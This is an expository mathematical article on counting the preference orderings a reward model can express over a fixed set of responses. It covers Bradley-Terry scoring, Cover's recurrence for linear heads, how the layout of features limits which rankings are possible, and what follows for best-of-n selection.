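# How many distinct preference orderings a reward model can express over a fixed set of responses

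## Reward models and the rankings they produce

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, with a higher number meaning a better response. Developers use reward models to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to write responses that score well. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes reward models as proxy objectives, meaning that the score stands in for human judgement during this training.

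When a reward model scores several responses to the same prompt, the scores put the responses in order. Three responses have six possible orders, ten have 3,628,800, and n responses have n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1. A kind of reward model may be able to produce all of these orders or only a few, depending on how it represents the responses and how many adjustable weights it has. The count matters because training can only produce an order that some setting of the weights gives, so more data will not help if the order people want is not among them.

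### Learning scores from comparisons

Raters find it hard to give a piece of writing an absolute score. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a rater who cannot tell whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the better of two. The training data are therefore mostly pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen by the rater and one rejected.

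The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 with a long history in rating sports teams, turns such choices into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two responses have equal rewards, the model gives each a probability of one half of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1.1, the higher-scoring response has a probability of about three quarters. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the choices the raters made.

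Suppose a trained model gives three responses to one prompt the scores 1.2, 0.4 and −0.7. The formula then predicts that raters will prefer the first to the second 69% of the time, the second to the third 75% of the time, and the first to the third 87% of the time. The model scores each response separately, and the formula compares two responses by subtracting their scores, so a model trained only on pairs can rank any number of responses. Longer rankings can also serve as training data. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, a labeler ranked all K responses to a prompt, and the training procedure split that ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*).

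### Frozen features and trained features

Most reward models are built from language models. A language model converts a text into a long vector of numbers, and its last layer uses that vector to predict the next word. To make a reward model, a developer replaces the last layer with a scoring layer. The d numbers in the vector are the response's *features*. The simplest scoring layer is a *linear reward head*, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the products.

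Developers usually train the reward model in one of two ways. In the first, the developer freezes the language model and trains only the head. Zhu and colleagues analyse this case to keep the theory simple, though they note that InstructGPT also trained the features. In the second, the developer trains the whole network, head and features together. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, take this as the standard form of what they call an explicit reward model.

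Whether the features are frozen or trained matters a lot when counting the orderings a reward model can express. With frozen features, the n responses are fixed points in a d-dimensional space, and training changes only the d weights of a linear head. Training the whole network also moves the points.

The frozen set-up is also used in practice. The reward model in *OR Else* (2026), a paper on training language models against a reward, is a frozen Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, with a trainable head on its 2,048 features. The head is a small nonlinear neural network with about a million weights. *TASTE* (2026) puts a trained preference head on a frozen image-and-text encoder to judge graphic design.

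Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, sort current reward models into discriminative ones, which output a score through a linear layer, and generative ones, which read a pair of responses and write a judgement of which is better. Some models fall between the two. *RLBFF* (2025) has a language model answer Yes or No to whether a response satisfies a stated principle, and uses the log-probability of Yes minus that of No as the reward, so it produces a score without a separate head. Razin and colleagues also study implicit reward models, which compute the reward from how much more probable a response is under one language model than under a reference model. Some systems use rules instead of a learned reward, and Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, treat rule-based rewards, such as a check on whether a final answer is correct, as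 a separate category. Such rules tend to leave many responses tied.

For ranking, the important split is between models that give each response its own number and models that only judge pairs.

### One trained model, many possible rankings

A *ranking* orders the n responses from best to worst, without ties. A family of reward models consists of all models with the same design and any setting of the weights. An *expressible ranking* is one that some setting of the weights produces, and the *ranking set* contains all the family's expressible rankings on those responses. If the ranking set contains all n! rankings, the family is *rank-realizable* on those responses.

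In the smallest example, three responses have a single feature with values 1, 2 and 3, and the reward is that feature times a weight w. Any positive w ranks the third response first and the first response last. Any negative w reverses the order, and w = 0 ties all three. The ranking set therefore contains two of the six possible strict orderings, and training cannot make this family rank the middle response above both others.

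A trained reward model has one setting of its weights and so gives one ranking, and the usual evaluation looks only at that ranking. Razin and colleagues define accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher reward, with half credit for a tie. Low accuracy can mean that training stopped at poor weights or that no weights would have done better. Accuracy does not distinguish these cases because it does not measure the ranking set, which includes the rankings the model would give with other weights. The reward head in *OR Else* agreed with 60–61% of the preference pairs it had trained on, where random guessing would get 50%. With a million weights and 8,000 pairs, it seems likely that some other setting would have matched far more of them.

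### Every ranking, but no cycles

The most flexible reward model is a table with one free score for each response. It is rank-realizable for any n, because scores of n for the best response, n − 1 for the second, and so on down to 1 produce any given ranking. The table cannot score responses it does not list, but its ranking set has size n!, the maximum for any model that scores responses one at a time.

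Pairwise judgements can express more patterns of preference than rankings can. With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and if each pair can go either way there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) patterns of winners. For n ≥ 4, most of these contain a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Scores cannot reproduce a cycle, since r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A) would make r(A) larger than itself.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which three responses form a cycle, each beating the next two thirds of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each of those win rates requires a reward gap of log 2, about 0.69. The three gaps would add up to 2.08, but reward differences around a cycle always add up to zero, so no set of rewards can reproduce all three win rates.

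When no pair is tied, a reward that agrees with every pairwise preference exists if and only if the preferences contain no cycle, as Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They do not assume the Bradley–Terry formula, only that the preferred response in each pair gets the higher reward. The contradiction above is the half of the proof showing that a cycle rules out such a reward.

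Conversely, suppose there is no cycle. Then some response beats all the others. Otherwise, we could start at any response and keep moving to one that beats the current one. With finitely many responses, we would eventually return to one we had already visited, which would complete a cycle. Putting the unbeaten response first and repeating with the rest gives a ranking, which the table of scores described above expresses. Each cycle-free pattern therefore corresponds to exactly one ranking, so there are exactly n! such patterns.

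Liu and colleagues also show that checking triples is enough to detect a cycle, because any cycle implies a cycle of three. Suppose the shortest cycle had more than three members, with A beating B and B beating C. If C beats A, those three form a shorter cycle. If A beats C, dropping B leaves a shorter cycle. Both cases contradict the choice of the shortest cycle.

For three responses there are 8 patterns of pairwise preferences. Two of them are cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A, and the reverse), which leaves 6 rankings. For four responses there are 64 patterns and 24 rankings, so 40 patterns contain a cycle, and the gap widens quickly as more responses are added.

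| Responses | Pairs | Patterns of winners | Rankings (n!) | Bits to name one ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 45 | about 3.5 × 10^13 | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 2^499,500 | about 4 × 10^2567 | about 8,530 |

At ten responses only about one pattern in ten million is a ranking.

Models that take both responses as input together can express the other patterns too. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues for learning pairwise preferences directly, since pooling the votes of several raters can produce a cycle even when each rater is consistent. However, in a worked example in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), the upper bound on a general pairwise estimator's error is larger than a reward model's by a factor of order √K for K responses on the same annotation budget. This is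 because the reward model pools all the raters' judgments of a response, while the pairwise estimator learns each pair separately. In *TASTE*, replacing the scalar score with a head that takes both designs as input raised accuracy modestly, from 0.583 to 0.611. That gain need not come from cycles, since a joint head may pick up on details of the comparison that two separate scores miss.

Reinforcement learning usually requires a single number for each response. Wang and colleagues use a generative model to judge every pair in a group, then use the number of wins for each response as its reward. When the judgements form a cycle, they look for the ranking that agrees with the most judgements, weighting each by how often the model repeated it. The resulting rewards are still subject to the n! limit, whatever preferences the judge could express.

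### Why only differences count

The Bradley–Terry formula depends on the rewards only through the difference r(A) − r(B). Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so training cannot determine where zero lies on the scale, and a score of 1.2 means nothing without another score to compare it with. If raters only compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves the fit unchanged, so the fit alone does not show that a higher-scored response to one prompt is better than a lower-scored response to another.

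Multiplying every reward by a positive number changes the predictions but not the ranking. Scaling the three example scores by ten, for instance, raises the first response's chance against the second from 69% to 99.97%. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that learning the true reward up to any increasing transformation is enough, since the purpose of a reward model is to pick out the good responses. Cubing all the scores, for example, would preserve the ranking.

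Reinforcement learning uses slightly more information than the ranking. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, subtracts the mean reward of a group of responses from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Shifting all the rewards or multiplying them by a positive constant has no effect, but cubing them would change their relative gaps and hence the size of the updates. Two reward models with the same ranking can therefore train a language model somewhat differently, even though they count as one preference ordering.

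For a linear reward head, only the direction of the weight vector therefore matters when counting rankings. Adding a constant to the output does not change the ranking, and neither does changing the vector's length, because doubling every weight doubles every reward.

### Measuring the ranking set in bits

Factorials grow quickly, so their logarithms are easier to compare. Identifying one item out of N takes log₂ N bits, so identifying one of the n! rankings of n responses takes log₂ n! bits, or roughly n log₂ n − 1.44n. For 1,000 responses, that is about 8,530 bits, or 8.5 bits per response. The 499,500 pairwise outcomes would take 499,500 bits if they were independent, so ruling out cycles reduces the number of bits needed by more than 98%.

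The same scale applies to any family of reward models, using the base-2 logarithm of the number of rankings in its ranking set. A family that can express a million rankings of 1,000 responses has about 20 bits out of a possible 8,530. A family with half the possible bits, 4,265, can express far fewer than half the rankings, only about the square root of the total number.

Each comparison by a rater supplies at most one bit of information about a ranking. Sun and colleagues contrast the number of comparisons available in two uses of Bradley–Terry. In Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models, 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, and a ranking of 130 items needs only about 730 bits. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in a single comparison, so 1,000 responses yield 500 comparisons. Even if all 1,000 responses belonged to one prompt, those comparisons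 could supply at most 500 of the 8,530 bits needed to rank them. The features and the design of the scoring layer determine the rest of the order.

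## The exact count for a linear reward head

The number of rankings that a linear reward head on frozen features can express has an exact formula. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, asked how many ways an art judge could rank n paintings, each with d numerical attributes, by taking weighted averages of the attributes. A linear head ranks responses by their features in the same way, giving a response with feature vector x the reward w·x, where w is the vector of weights. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this linear model as an analytically convenient special case.

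Cover proved that if the n feature vectors are in general position, the number of expressible rankings depends only on n and d. Call it Q(n, d). It satisfies the recurrence

Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n · Q(n, d − 1),

with starting values Q(2, d) = 2 for every d ≥ 1 and Q(n, 1) = 2 for every n ≥ 2. Two responses have two possible orders, and a single feature can only rank responses by increasing or decreasing value.

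Cover's definition of general position rules out three points on a line, four in a plane and so on, up to the dimension of the space. The proof needs a slightly stricter condition, since the four corners of a parallelogram satisfy Cover's definition but give only 8 rankings instead of 12. Kamiya and Takemura (2002), in *Characterization of Rankings Generated by Linear Discriminant Analysis*, require, roughly, that any d or fewer of the difference vectors between responses be linearly independent unless the pairs involved form a loop, as A–B, B–C and C–A do. Feature vectors drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet this condition with probability one.

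### Each ranking is a cone of weight vectors

A linear head with weight vector w gives two responses with feature vectors x₁ and x₂ the same score when w·(x₁ − x₂) = 0. The weight vectors that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane through the origin, which is a line if there are two features and a plane if there are three. The first response scores higher for weight vectors on one side of the hyperplane, and the second scores higher for those on the other side.

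With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 such hyperplanes, which cut the space of weight vectors into regions. Weight vectors in the same region order every pair the same way and so give the same ranking, while vectors in different regions are separated by at least one hyperplane and so order at least one pair differently. The number of expressible rankings therefore equals the number of regions.

Each region is a cone, because only the direction of w affects the ranking. It is convex because if two weight vectors both put A above B, so does any average of them. Replacing w with −w reverses the ranking, so the cones come in opposite pairs and every count is even. For this reason, sequence *A087644* in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists half of each count.

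### Proving the recurrence

Suppose n responses cut weight space into Q(n, d) cones. Adding another response introduces n new hyperplanes, one for each tie between the new response and an old one. The proof counts how many extra cones these hyperplanes create.

The first step is to count the old cones that a single new hyperplane passes through. Let H be the hyperplane, of dimension d − 1, on which the new response ties with response 1. For a weight vector w in H, replacing x with its perpendicular projection onto H leaves the reward w·x unchanged, because the part removed is perpendicular to w. Within H, then, the old hyperplanes are the tie hyperplanes of n projected responses with d − 1 features. The projected points are again in general position, so the old hyperplanes cut H into Q(n, d − 1) pieces. Each piece lies inside one old cone, and no cone contains two pieces because the cones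 are convex. So H passes through exactly Q(n, d − 1) old cones.

Two new hyperplanes never cross inside an old cone. Suppose w lies on the hyperplane where the new response ties with response 1 and on the one where it ties with response 2. Then responses 1 and 2 have the same reward, so w lies on an old hyperplane and therefore not inside an old cone.

The new hyperplanes therefore do not cross inside any old cone, so a cone that m of them pass through becomes m + 1 cones, a gain of one for each hyperplane. Each of the n new hyperplanes passes through Q(n, d − 1) old cones, so the total gain is n · Q(n, d − 1). Adding this to the Q(n, d) old cones gives the recurrence Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n · Q(n, d − 1). If the smaller counts do not depend on the layout, neither does this sum, so by induction the count is the same for every layout in general position.

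Inside one old cone, the order of the old responses is fixed, and crossing a slice swaps the new response with one of its neighbours in the ranking. In a cone with m slices, the new response can therefore take m + 1 different places among the old ones.

### Four responses and two features

Let responses A, B, C and D have the feature vectors (4, 1), (3, 3), (1, 4) and (0, 0). A linear reward head can express all six rankings of A, B and C, since Q(3, 2) = Q(2, 2) + 2 · Q(2, 1) = 2 + 4 = 6. Adding D creates three new lines through the origin. Each passes through Q(3, 1) = 2 of the six cones, so there are six new cones and twelve in all.

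To list them, start with w = (1, 0), which counts only the first feature and gives the order A, B, C, D. Then turn w through a full circle. Every pair ties at two opposite directions, so the six pairs produce twelve ties, and at each of them two neighbouring responses swap. Sorted by the order of A, B and C, the resulting rankings are:

| Order of A, B and C | Rankings once D is added | Number |
|---|---|---|
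| A B C | ABCD, ABDC, ADBC, DABC | 4 |
| B A C | BACD | 1 |
| B C A | BCAD | 1 |
| C B A | CBAD, CBDA, CDBA, DCBA | 4 |
| C A B | DCAB | 1 |
| A C B | DACB | 1 |

All three new lines pass through the first cone and its opposite, C B A, and none touches the other four. D can therefore go anywhere in the order A B C, but in the order B A C it has to come last. No weights give the other twelve of the 24 rankings, such as A, C, B, D. A different layout would divide the slices differently among the cones and might allow a different set of rankings, but the total would still be twelve.

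### The counts up to ten responses

Each entry in the next table equals the entry above it plus n times the entry above and to the left, where n is the number of responses for the row above. Smith (2014) gives a larger table, with up to nine features and 19 responses.

| Responses | 1 feature | 2 features | 3 features | 4 features | 5 features | All rankings (n!) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
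| 4 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 72 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 6 | 2 | 30 | 172 | 480 | 720 | 720 |
| 7 | 2 | 42 | 352 | 1,512 | 3,600 | 5,040 |
| 8 | 2 | 56 | 646 | 3,976 | 14,184 | 40,320 |
| 9 | 2 | 72 | 1,094 | 9,144 | 45,992 | 362,880 |
| 10 | 2 | 90 | 1,742 | 18,990 | 128,288 | 3,628,800 |

With two features the count is n(n − 1), so a two-feature head can produce only 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings of ten responses. Three features allow 1,742 and four allow 18,990, still about half of one percent of the total.

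The count reaches n! once d ≥ n − 1. For any choice of target rewards, matching the n − 1 reward differences from the last response means solving n − 1 linear equations in the d unknown weights. When the responses are in general position and d ≥ n − 1, these equations are independent and so have a solution. The head can therefore produce any set of reward differences, and hence any ordering, just like a table with one free score per response.

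With n = d + 2 responses, Q(n, d) is below n!, and Smith shows that no arrangement of the features gives a count above Q(n, d). The rank-capacity of a linear head, the size of the largest set of responses it can rank in every possible order, is therefore d + 1. A linear head on the 2,048 features of the small Llama model used in *OR Else* would have a rank-capacity of 2,049, far more responses than anyone samples for one prompt.

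### A formula found several times

Researchers in several fields arrived at this count, mostly without knowing of each other. Smith also rediscovered it, and the earliest version he found is from 1956, by the MIT psychologist Joseph Bennett (CASBS, *Joseph Bennett*). Bennett wanted to infer from people's rank orders how many independent factors lay behind their scores. He gave the recurrence without a proof and died the same year. Cover came to the problem from pattern classification and published the proof in 1967. In 1977 I. J. Good and T. N. Tideman, who did not know Cover's paper, solved a closely related problem about voters who rank candidates by distance.

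The closed form came in between. Applying the recurrence repeatedly gives

Q(n, d) = 2 (S₀ + S₁ + … + S₍d−1₎),

where S₀ = 1 and Sₖ is the sum of all products of k different numbers from the list 2, 3, …, n − 1. For n = 4 and d = 2 this is 2 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 12. Cover noticed that these sums looked like Stirling numbers of the first kind, but wrote that he had not found a natural way to express Q through them.

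The Stirling number c(n, k), taken without its sign, is the number of permutations of n items that have exactly k cycles. A cycle is a group of items that a permutation passes round in a loop, and an item that stays put is a cycle of its own. Swapping two items and leaving the rest alone makes n − 1 cycles, so c(n, n − 1) is the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. In 1974 Henry Gould used Cover's result to show that

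Q(n, d) = 2 [c(n, n − d + 1) + c(n, n − d + 3) + c(n, n − d + 5) + …],

where the sum stops when the second number would exceed n. For ten responses and four features, it is 2 × (9,450 + 45) = 18,990.

The sums Sₖ are the coefficients of tᵏ in the polynomial (1 + 2t)(1 + 3t)…(1 + (n − 1)t). The Stirling numbers c(n, n − k) are the coefficients of tᵏ in the same polynomial multiplied by (1 + t). Hence c(n, n − k) = Sₖ + Sₖ₋₁, and grouping the terms of the first formula in pairs, starting from the last, gives Gould's formula.

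Zaslavsky's *Perpendicular dissections of space* (2010) explains, for the distance version of the problem, why numbers about permutations appear when counting regions of space. The number of regions depends only on how the hyperplanes intersect, and each intersection corresponds to a pattern of ties. If A ties with B and C ties with D, for instance, the responses fall into the groups {A, B} and {C, D}. The intersections therefore match the ways of dividing the responses into groups, and the theory of hyperplane arrangements gives Stirling numbers for that structure. Kamiya and Takemura proved the formula for linear heads with a similar argument.

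### Growth with a fixed number of features

When n is much larger than d, the first Stirling number in Gould's formula is much larger than the rest. Most permutations with n − d + 1 cycles consist of d − 1 separate swaps, with every other item left in place. There are about n^(2(d−1)) / (2^(d−1) · (d − 1)!) of these, and doubling gives

Q(n, d) ≈ n^(2(d−1)) / (2^(d−2) · (d − 1)!).

*Permutations of point sets in ℝᵈ* (Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) uses the same argument about swaps to find how the distance count grows. For a fixed number of features, the count grows as a power of n, while n! grows faster than any power.

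For 1,000 responses and ten features, the formula gives about 10^46 rankings. Specifying one of them takes 153 bits, compared with 8,530 for an arbitrary ranking. Doubling the number of responses adds only 18 bits for the linear head, but more than 10,000 for an arbitrary ranking. Since each comparison provides at most one bit, restricting the rankings to those the head can express reduces the lower limit on the comparisons needed to identify one from about 8,530 to 153.

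### The share of rankings as a run of coin flips

Cover also gave the share Q(n, d)/n! a reading in terms of probability. Suppose someone picks one of the n! rankings at random, and let P(n, d) be the chance that a linear head can express it. Dividing the recurrence by (n + 1)! gives

P(n + 1, d) = 1/(n + 1) · P(n, d) + n/(n + 1) · P(n, d − 1).

The share of strict rankings that a linear reward head can express can be calculated with coin flips. The process starts with two responses and d features, then flips a coin for each additional response up to the nth. The coin for the kth response lands heads with probability 1/k. Tails uses up one feature, and heads uses none. A reward head with no features left gives every response the same reward, so it cannot express any strict ranking. The share is therefore the probability of at most d − 1 tails in n − 2 flips, or equivalently of at least n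 − d − 1 heads.

With four responses and two features, there are two coins, which land heads with probabilities 1/3 and 1/4. The share of rankings a linear reward model can express equals the probability that at least one coin lands heads. Both land tails with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so the model can express half of the rankings, or 12 of 24.

The same calculation works for any n = d + 2, where a single heads is again enough. The chance of no heads is 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (n − 1)/n = 2/n, so the share of rankings that can be expressed is 1 − 2/n = d/(d + 2). So if d is large, the first response beyond the rank-capacity rules out only a small part of the rankings.

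### Where the share falls

The later coins land heads very rarely, so almost every additional response uses up a feature. The expected number of heads is 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln n − 0.92. The share falls below one half when the required number of heads, n − d − 1, is about equal to the expected number, which happens when n exceeds d by roughly ln n.

The table shows the share for three sizes of head.

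| Responses in excess of features (n − d) | 4 features | 9 features | 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 82% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 30% | 50% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 10% | 23% | 98% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 2% | 87% |
| 8 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 61% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 0.02% | 46% |

For 4,096 features, ln n is 8.3, and the share of orderings the head can express first falls below one half at 4,105 responses. It is about 3.5% at 4,110 responses and less than one in 100,000 at 4,120. The fall is abrupt on the scale of thousands of responses, but it does not begin exactly at the rank-capacity.

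Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, write that for any set of more than d + 1 candidates "most rankings are unavailable". This is true for their example of three responses with a single feature, but not for four responses with two features, where exactly half are unavailable. With five responses and three features, 72 of the 120 rankings are available, and with 4,098 responses and 4,096 features, all but about one in 2,000 are available. Some rankings are unavailable for every layout with more than d + 1 responses, but "most" becomes correct only once n exceeds d by roughly ln n. The error does little harm to their argument, which concerns cases where the candidates far outnumber the features. Their candidates are prompt–response pairs pooled over all prompts, so a preference dataset easily contains more of them than a model has features.

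A linear reward head can express a large number of rankings even when they are a tiny share of all possible rankings. With 4,096 features and 8,192 responses, the chance that the head can express a randomly chosen ranking is practically zero. Yet it can express around 2^57,000 rankings, so specifying one of them takes about 57,000 bits, some 60% of the roughly 94,700 needed to specify any ranking of 8,192 responses. That chance also applies only to random rankings, and people's rankings of real responses are far from random. If the features track what raters care about, the ranking they want may well be expressible even when nearly all others are not.

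## How the layout of the features changes the ranking set

Q(n, d) counts the rankings of feature vectors in general position. When the vectors are not in general position, a linear head can express fewer rankings, sometimes far fewer. Three responses with a single feature have only two rankings, and extra features do not add any if the responses still lie on one line. With the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the middle response's reward is the average of the other two for any weights, so it always comes second.

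Features from the last layer of a language model rarely line up exactly, but features with only a few possible values often do. Suppose nine responses are each marked 0, 1 or 2 for accuracy and for style, and every combination of marks occurs once. Their feature vectors form a 3×3 grid, which has only 16 rankings, compared with 72 for nine responses in general position in the plane.

The count drops because different pairs of responses can tie at the same weights. Two responses tie when the weight vector is perpendicular to the direction from one to the other, so pairs aligned in the same direction tie and swap places together. The grid has 36 pairs but only eight directions: horizontal, vertical, the two diagonals and the four directions of a knight's move in chess. As the weight vector turns through a full circle, it is perpendicular to each direction twice, which gives 16 rankings. The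 centre response ranks fifth in all of them because the other eight form four opposite pairs around it, and in each pair one response scores above the centre and the other below.

### The fewest and the most rankings

With two features, the number of rankings is always twice the number of directions, so the smallest number of rankings depends on how few directions n points in a plane can determine. Ungar proved in 1982 that if the points do not all lie on one line, they determine at least n directions when n is even and at least n − 1 when n is odd. For nine points the minimum is eight, so the 3×3 grid has as few rankings as possible for points not all on one line. A linear head on nine responses can therefore express two rankings, if the points all lie on one line, or at least 16.

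The same limit applies with more than two features. Carbonero and colleagues point out that one can project points from a higher-dimensional space onto a plane without putting them all on one line, and projection never creates new directions. If the responses do not all lie in one plane, they cite a stronger theorem that gives at least about 2n directions. Each new direction adds at least two rankings, so such a layout has at least about 4n rankings.

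Smith showed that no layout gives more rankings than one in general position. Edelman had already proved this differently in *Ordering points by linear functionals*, which obtains any other layout from a general one by letting more of the ties coincide, a change that cannot increase the number of rankings. Padrol and Philippe (2021), in *Sweeps, polytopes, oriented matroids, and allowable graphs of permutations*, extended the result to systems of rankings that obey the same combinatorial rules but do not come from any set of points.

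Edelman's lower bound for three or more features applies only to generic layouts. For the related problem of ranking points by distance, Carbonero and colleagues list the minimum number of rankings for layouts that fill the whole space as an open question.

For a particular feature matrix, the number N of distinct directions gives a quick upper bound. N hyperplanes through the origin cut d-dimensional space into at most

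2 [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d − 1)]

regions, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *The Rank-Collapse Principle for Quadratic Optimization* (2026) notes that this holds without general position. For the grid, N = 8 and d = 2, and the bound is exactly 16. For ten responses in general position with three features, N = 45 and the bound is 1,982, a little above the true count of 1,742.

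### Identical responses and redundant features

If two responses have identical feature vectors, every weight vector gives them the same reward, so the model can't express a strict ranking of the whole set. This happens when a language model writes the same text twice, or when the features are too coarse to distinguish two responses. The pair then counts as one response. For example, ten responses with four features have 18,990 strict rankings if they are in general position. If two of the ten are identical and the responses are otherwise in general position, there are 9,144 orderings, each with that pair tied.

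Redundant features reduce the number of possible rankings. If the third of three features is always the sum of the other two, the feature vectors lie in a plane, and ten responses have at most 90 rankings instead of 1,742. *Treewidth and the complexity of box-constrained quadratic programs* (2026) uses the term essential rank for the dimension of the space that the hyperplanes' perpendicular vectors span. For a reward head, these vectors are the differences between the responses' feature vectors. The hyperplanes divide the smaller space into as many regions as the full space, so d in Cover's formula should be the rank of the differences. A feature with the same value for every response adds nothing to this rank because it cancels in every difference.

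When features are strongly correlated but not exactly redundant, the number of expressible rankings stays the same, but most of them come from only a small share of weight directions. Suppose A = (1, 1), B = (2, 2.1) and C = (3, 3). The two features are nearly identical, but the three points do not lie on one line, so all six rankings are expressible. The two rankings with B in the middle take up 96.8% of all weight directions, and the four with B first or last share the remaining 3.2%.

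The rewards in those four rankings are also very close together. Nasipuri and colleagues define the best attainable margin of a set of preferences as the largest value that the smallest reward gap can reach when every weight lies between −1 and 1. This margin is 1.9 for the order C, B, A, with weights (1, 1), but only 0.067 for B, C, A, with weights of about (−0.97, 1). If a reward gap must be at least 0.1 to count as a preference, the head can express only two of the six rankings with weights in this range, the same number as with a single feature.

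### Equal counts, different rankings

Two layouts with the same number of rankings can allow different sets of rankings. Cover illustrated this with two sets of four points in a plane, each with 12 rankings. In one, the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, and any of them can come first. In the other, three points form a triangle and the fourth lies inside it, so no weights put the inner point first or last.

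The four responses of the earlier worked example, A = (4, 1), B = (3, 3), C = (1, 4) and D = (0, 0), form a quadrangle. In their 12 rankings, A comes first three times, B twice, C three times and D four times. If the responses are instead the corners of a triangle, A = (3, 0), B = (0, 3) and C = (0, 0), and a point inside it, M = (1, 1), each corner comes first four times and M never does. The corners can appear in any of their six orders, with M second or third, which gives all 12 rankings. Smith gives the version for d features, in which d + 1 corners can take any order and a point at the centre can take any of the d places between the first and the last.

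A count alone cannot distinguish the two layouts, but if raters like M best, the triangle layout cannot produce what they want.

### Only extreme responses can come first

The rule behind Cover's example holds for any number of features. If a response's feature vector is a weighted average of other responses' vectors, its reward is the same weighted average of their rewards. An average lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers averaged, so the response can never come strictly first or strictly last. Conversely, if a response is a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the feature vectors, then a hyperplane separates it from the others, and a weight vector perpendicular to that hyperplane puts it first. The responses that can come strictly first are therefore exactly the corners of the hull, which in the 3×3 grid are four of the nine responses.

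This matters for best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest reward. With a linear head, the winner is always a corner of the convex hull of the responses' feature vectors, apart from ties. Drawing more samples can surround a good response with others in feature space. No setting of the head's weights can then make that response win, so training the head on more preference data cannot fix the problem.

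The number of samples that can rank first depends strongly on the number of features. With one feature, only two of the n samples can. With two independent, normally distributed features, about a dozen of 1,000 samples can on average, and with 20 such features, almost all of them can. In the 20-feature case, suppose the weights equal a response's own feature vector x. Its reward is then the squared length of x, typically about 20, while the other rewards scatter around zero with a standard deviation equal to the length of x, about 4.5. To beat it, another response would have to score 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, which has a chance of about one in 260,000. Among 1,000 samples, a response of typical length therefore fails to rank first with these weights only about 0.4% of the time.

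A head on thousands of features is therefore unlikely to prevent many responses from ranking first, unless the features vary mostly along a few directions. A developer can check whether a response x can rank first by testing whether some weight vector w satisfies w·(x − y) ≥ 1 for every other response y. Checking the whole set takes one linear programme (a problem of optimizing a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities) for each of the n responses.

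The rule also means that a linear head cannot favour a middle value of a feature, such as a medium length when length is the only feature. Adding the square of the length as a second feature solves this by changing the layout of the responses, while the head stays linear. Lengths of 1, 2 and 3 become the vectors (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), which form a triangle, and the weights (4.1, −1) give rewards of 3.1, 4.2 and 3.3. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2018) describes this kind of preprocessing for ranking by weighted sums.

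### Testing a single ranking

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the feature vectors in the order of the ranking under test, best first. A linear head can express this ranking if and only if some weight vector w satisfies

w·(xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁) ≥ 1 for i = 1, …, n − 1.

A linear programme with d unknowns and n − 1 constraints can check whether some w produces a given ranking, in time polynomial in n and d. Each constraint requires the reward gap between two neighbouring responses in the ranking to be at least 1. The number 1 is arbitrary, since multiplying w by a large enough number raises every positive gap to at least 1. Constraining neighbouring pairs is enough because the reward gap between any two responses is the sum of the neighbouring gaps between them.

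In the triangle, the order A, M, B, C requires 2w₁ − w₂, w₁ − 2w₂ and 3w₂ to be at least 1. The weights (3, 1) satisfy all three constraints and give rewards of 9, 4, 3 and 0. The order M, A, B, C has no solution. The failure has a simple explanation in the form of multipliers for the constraints:

3(M − A) + 2(A − B) + 1(B − C) = 3M − A − B − C = (0, 0).

No weights can put the responses in this order. If some did, all three differences on the left would have positive rewards, and so would their weighted sum. But that sum is the zero vector, whose reward is zero.

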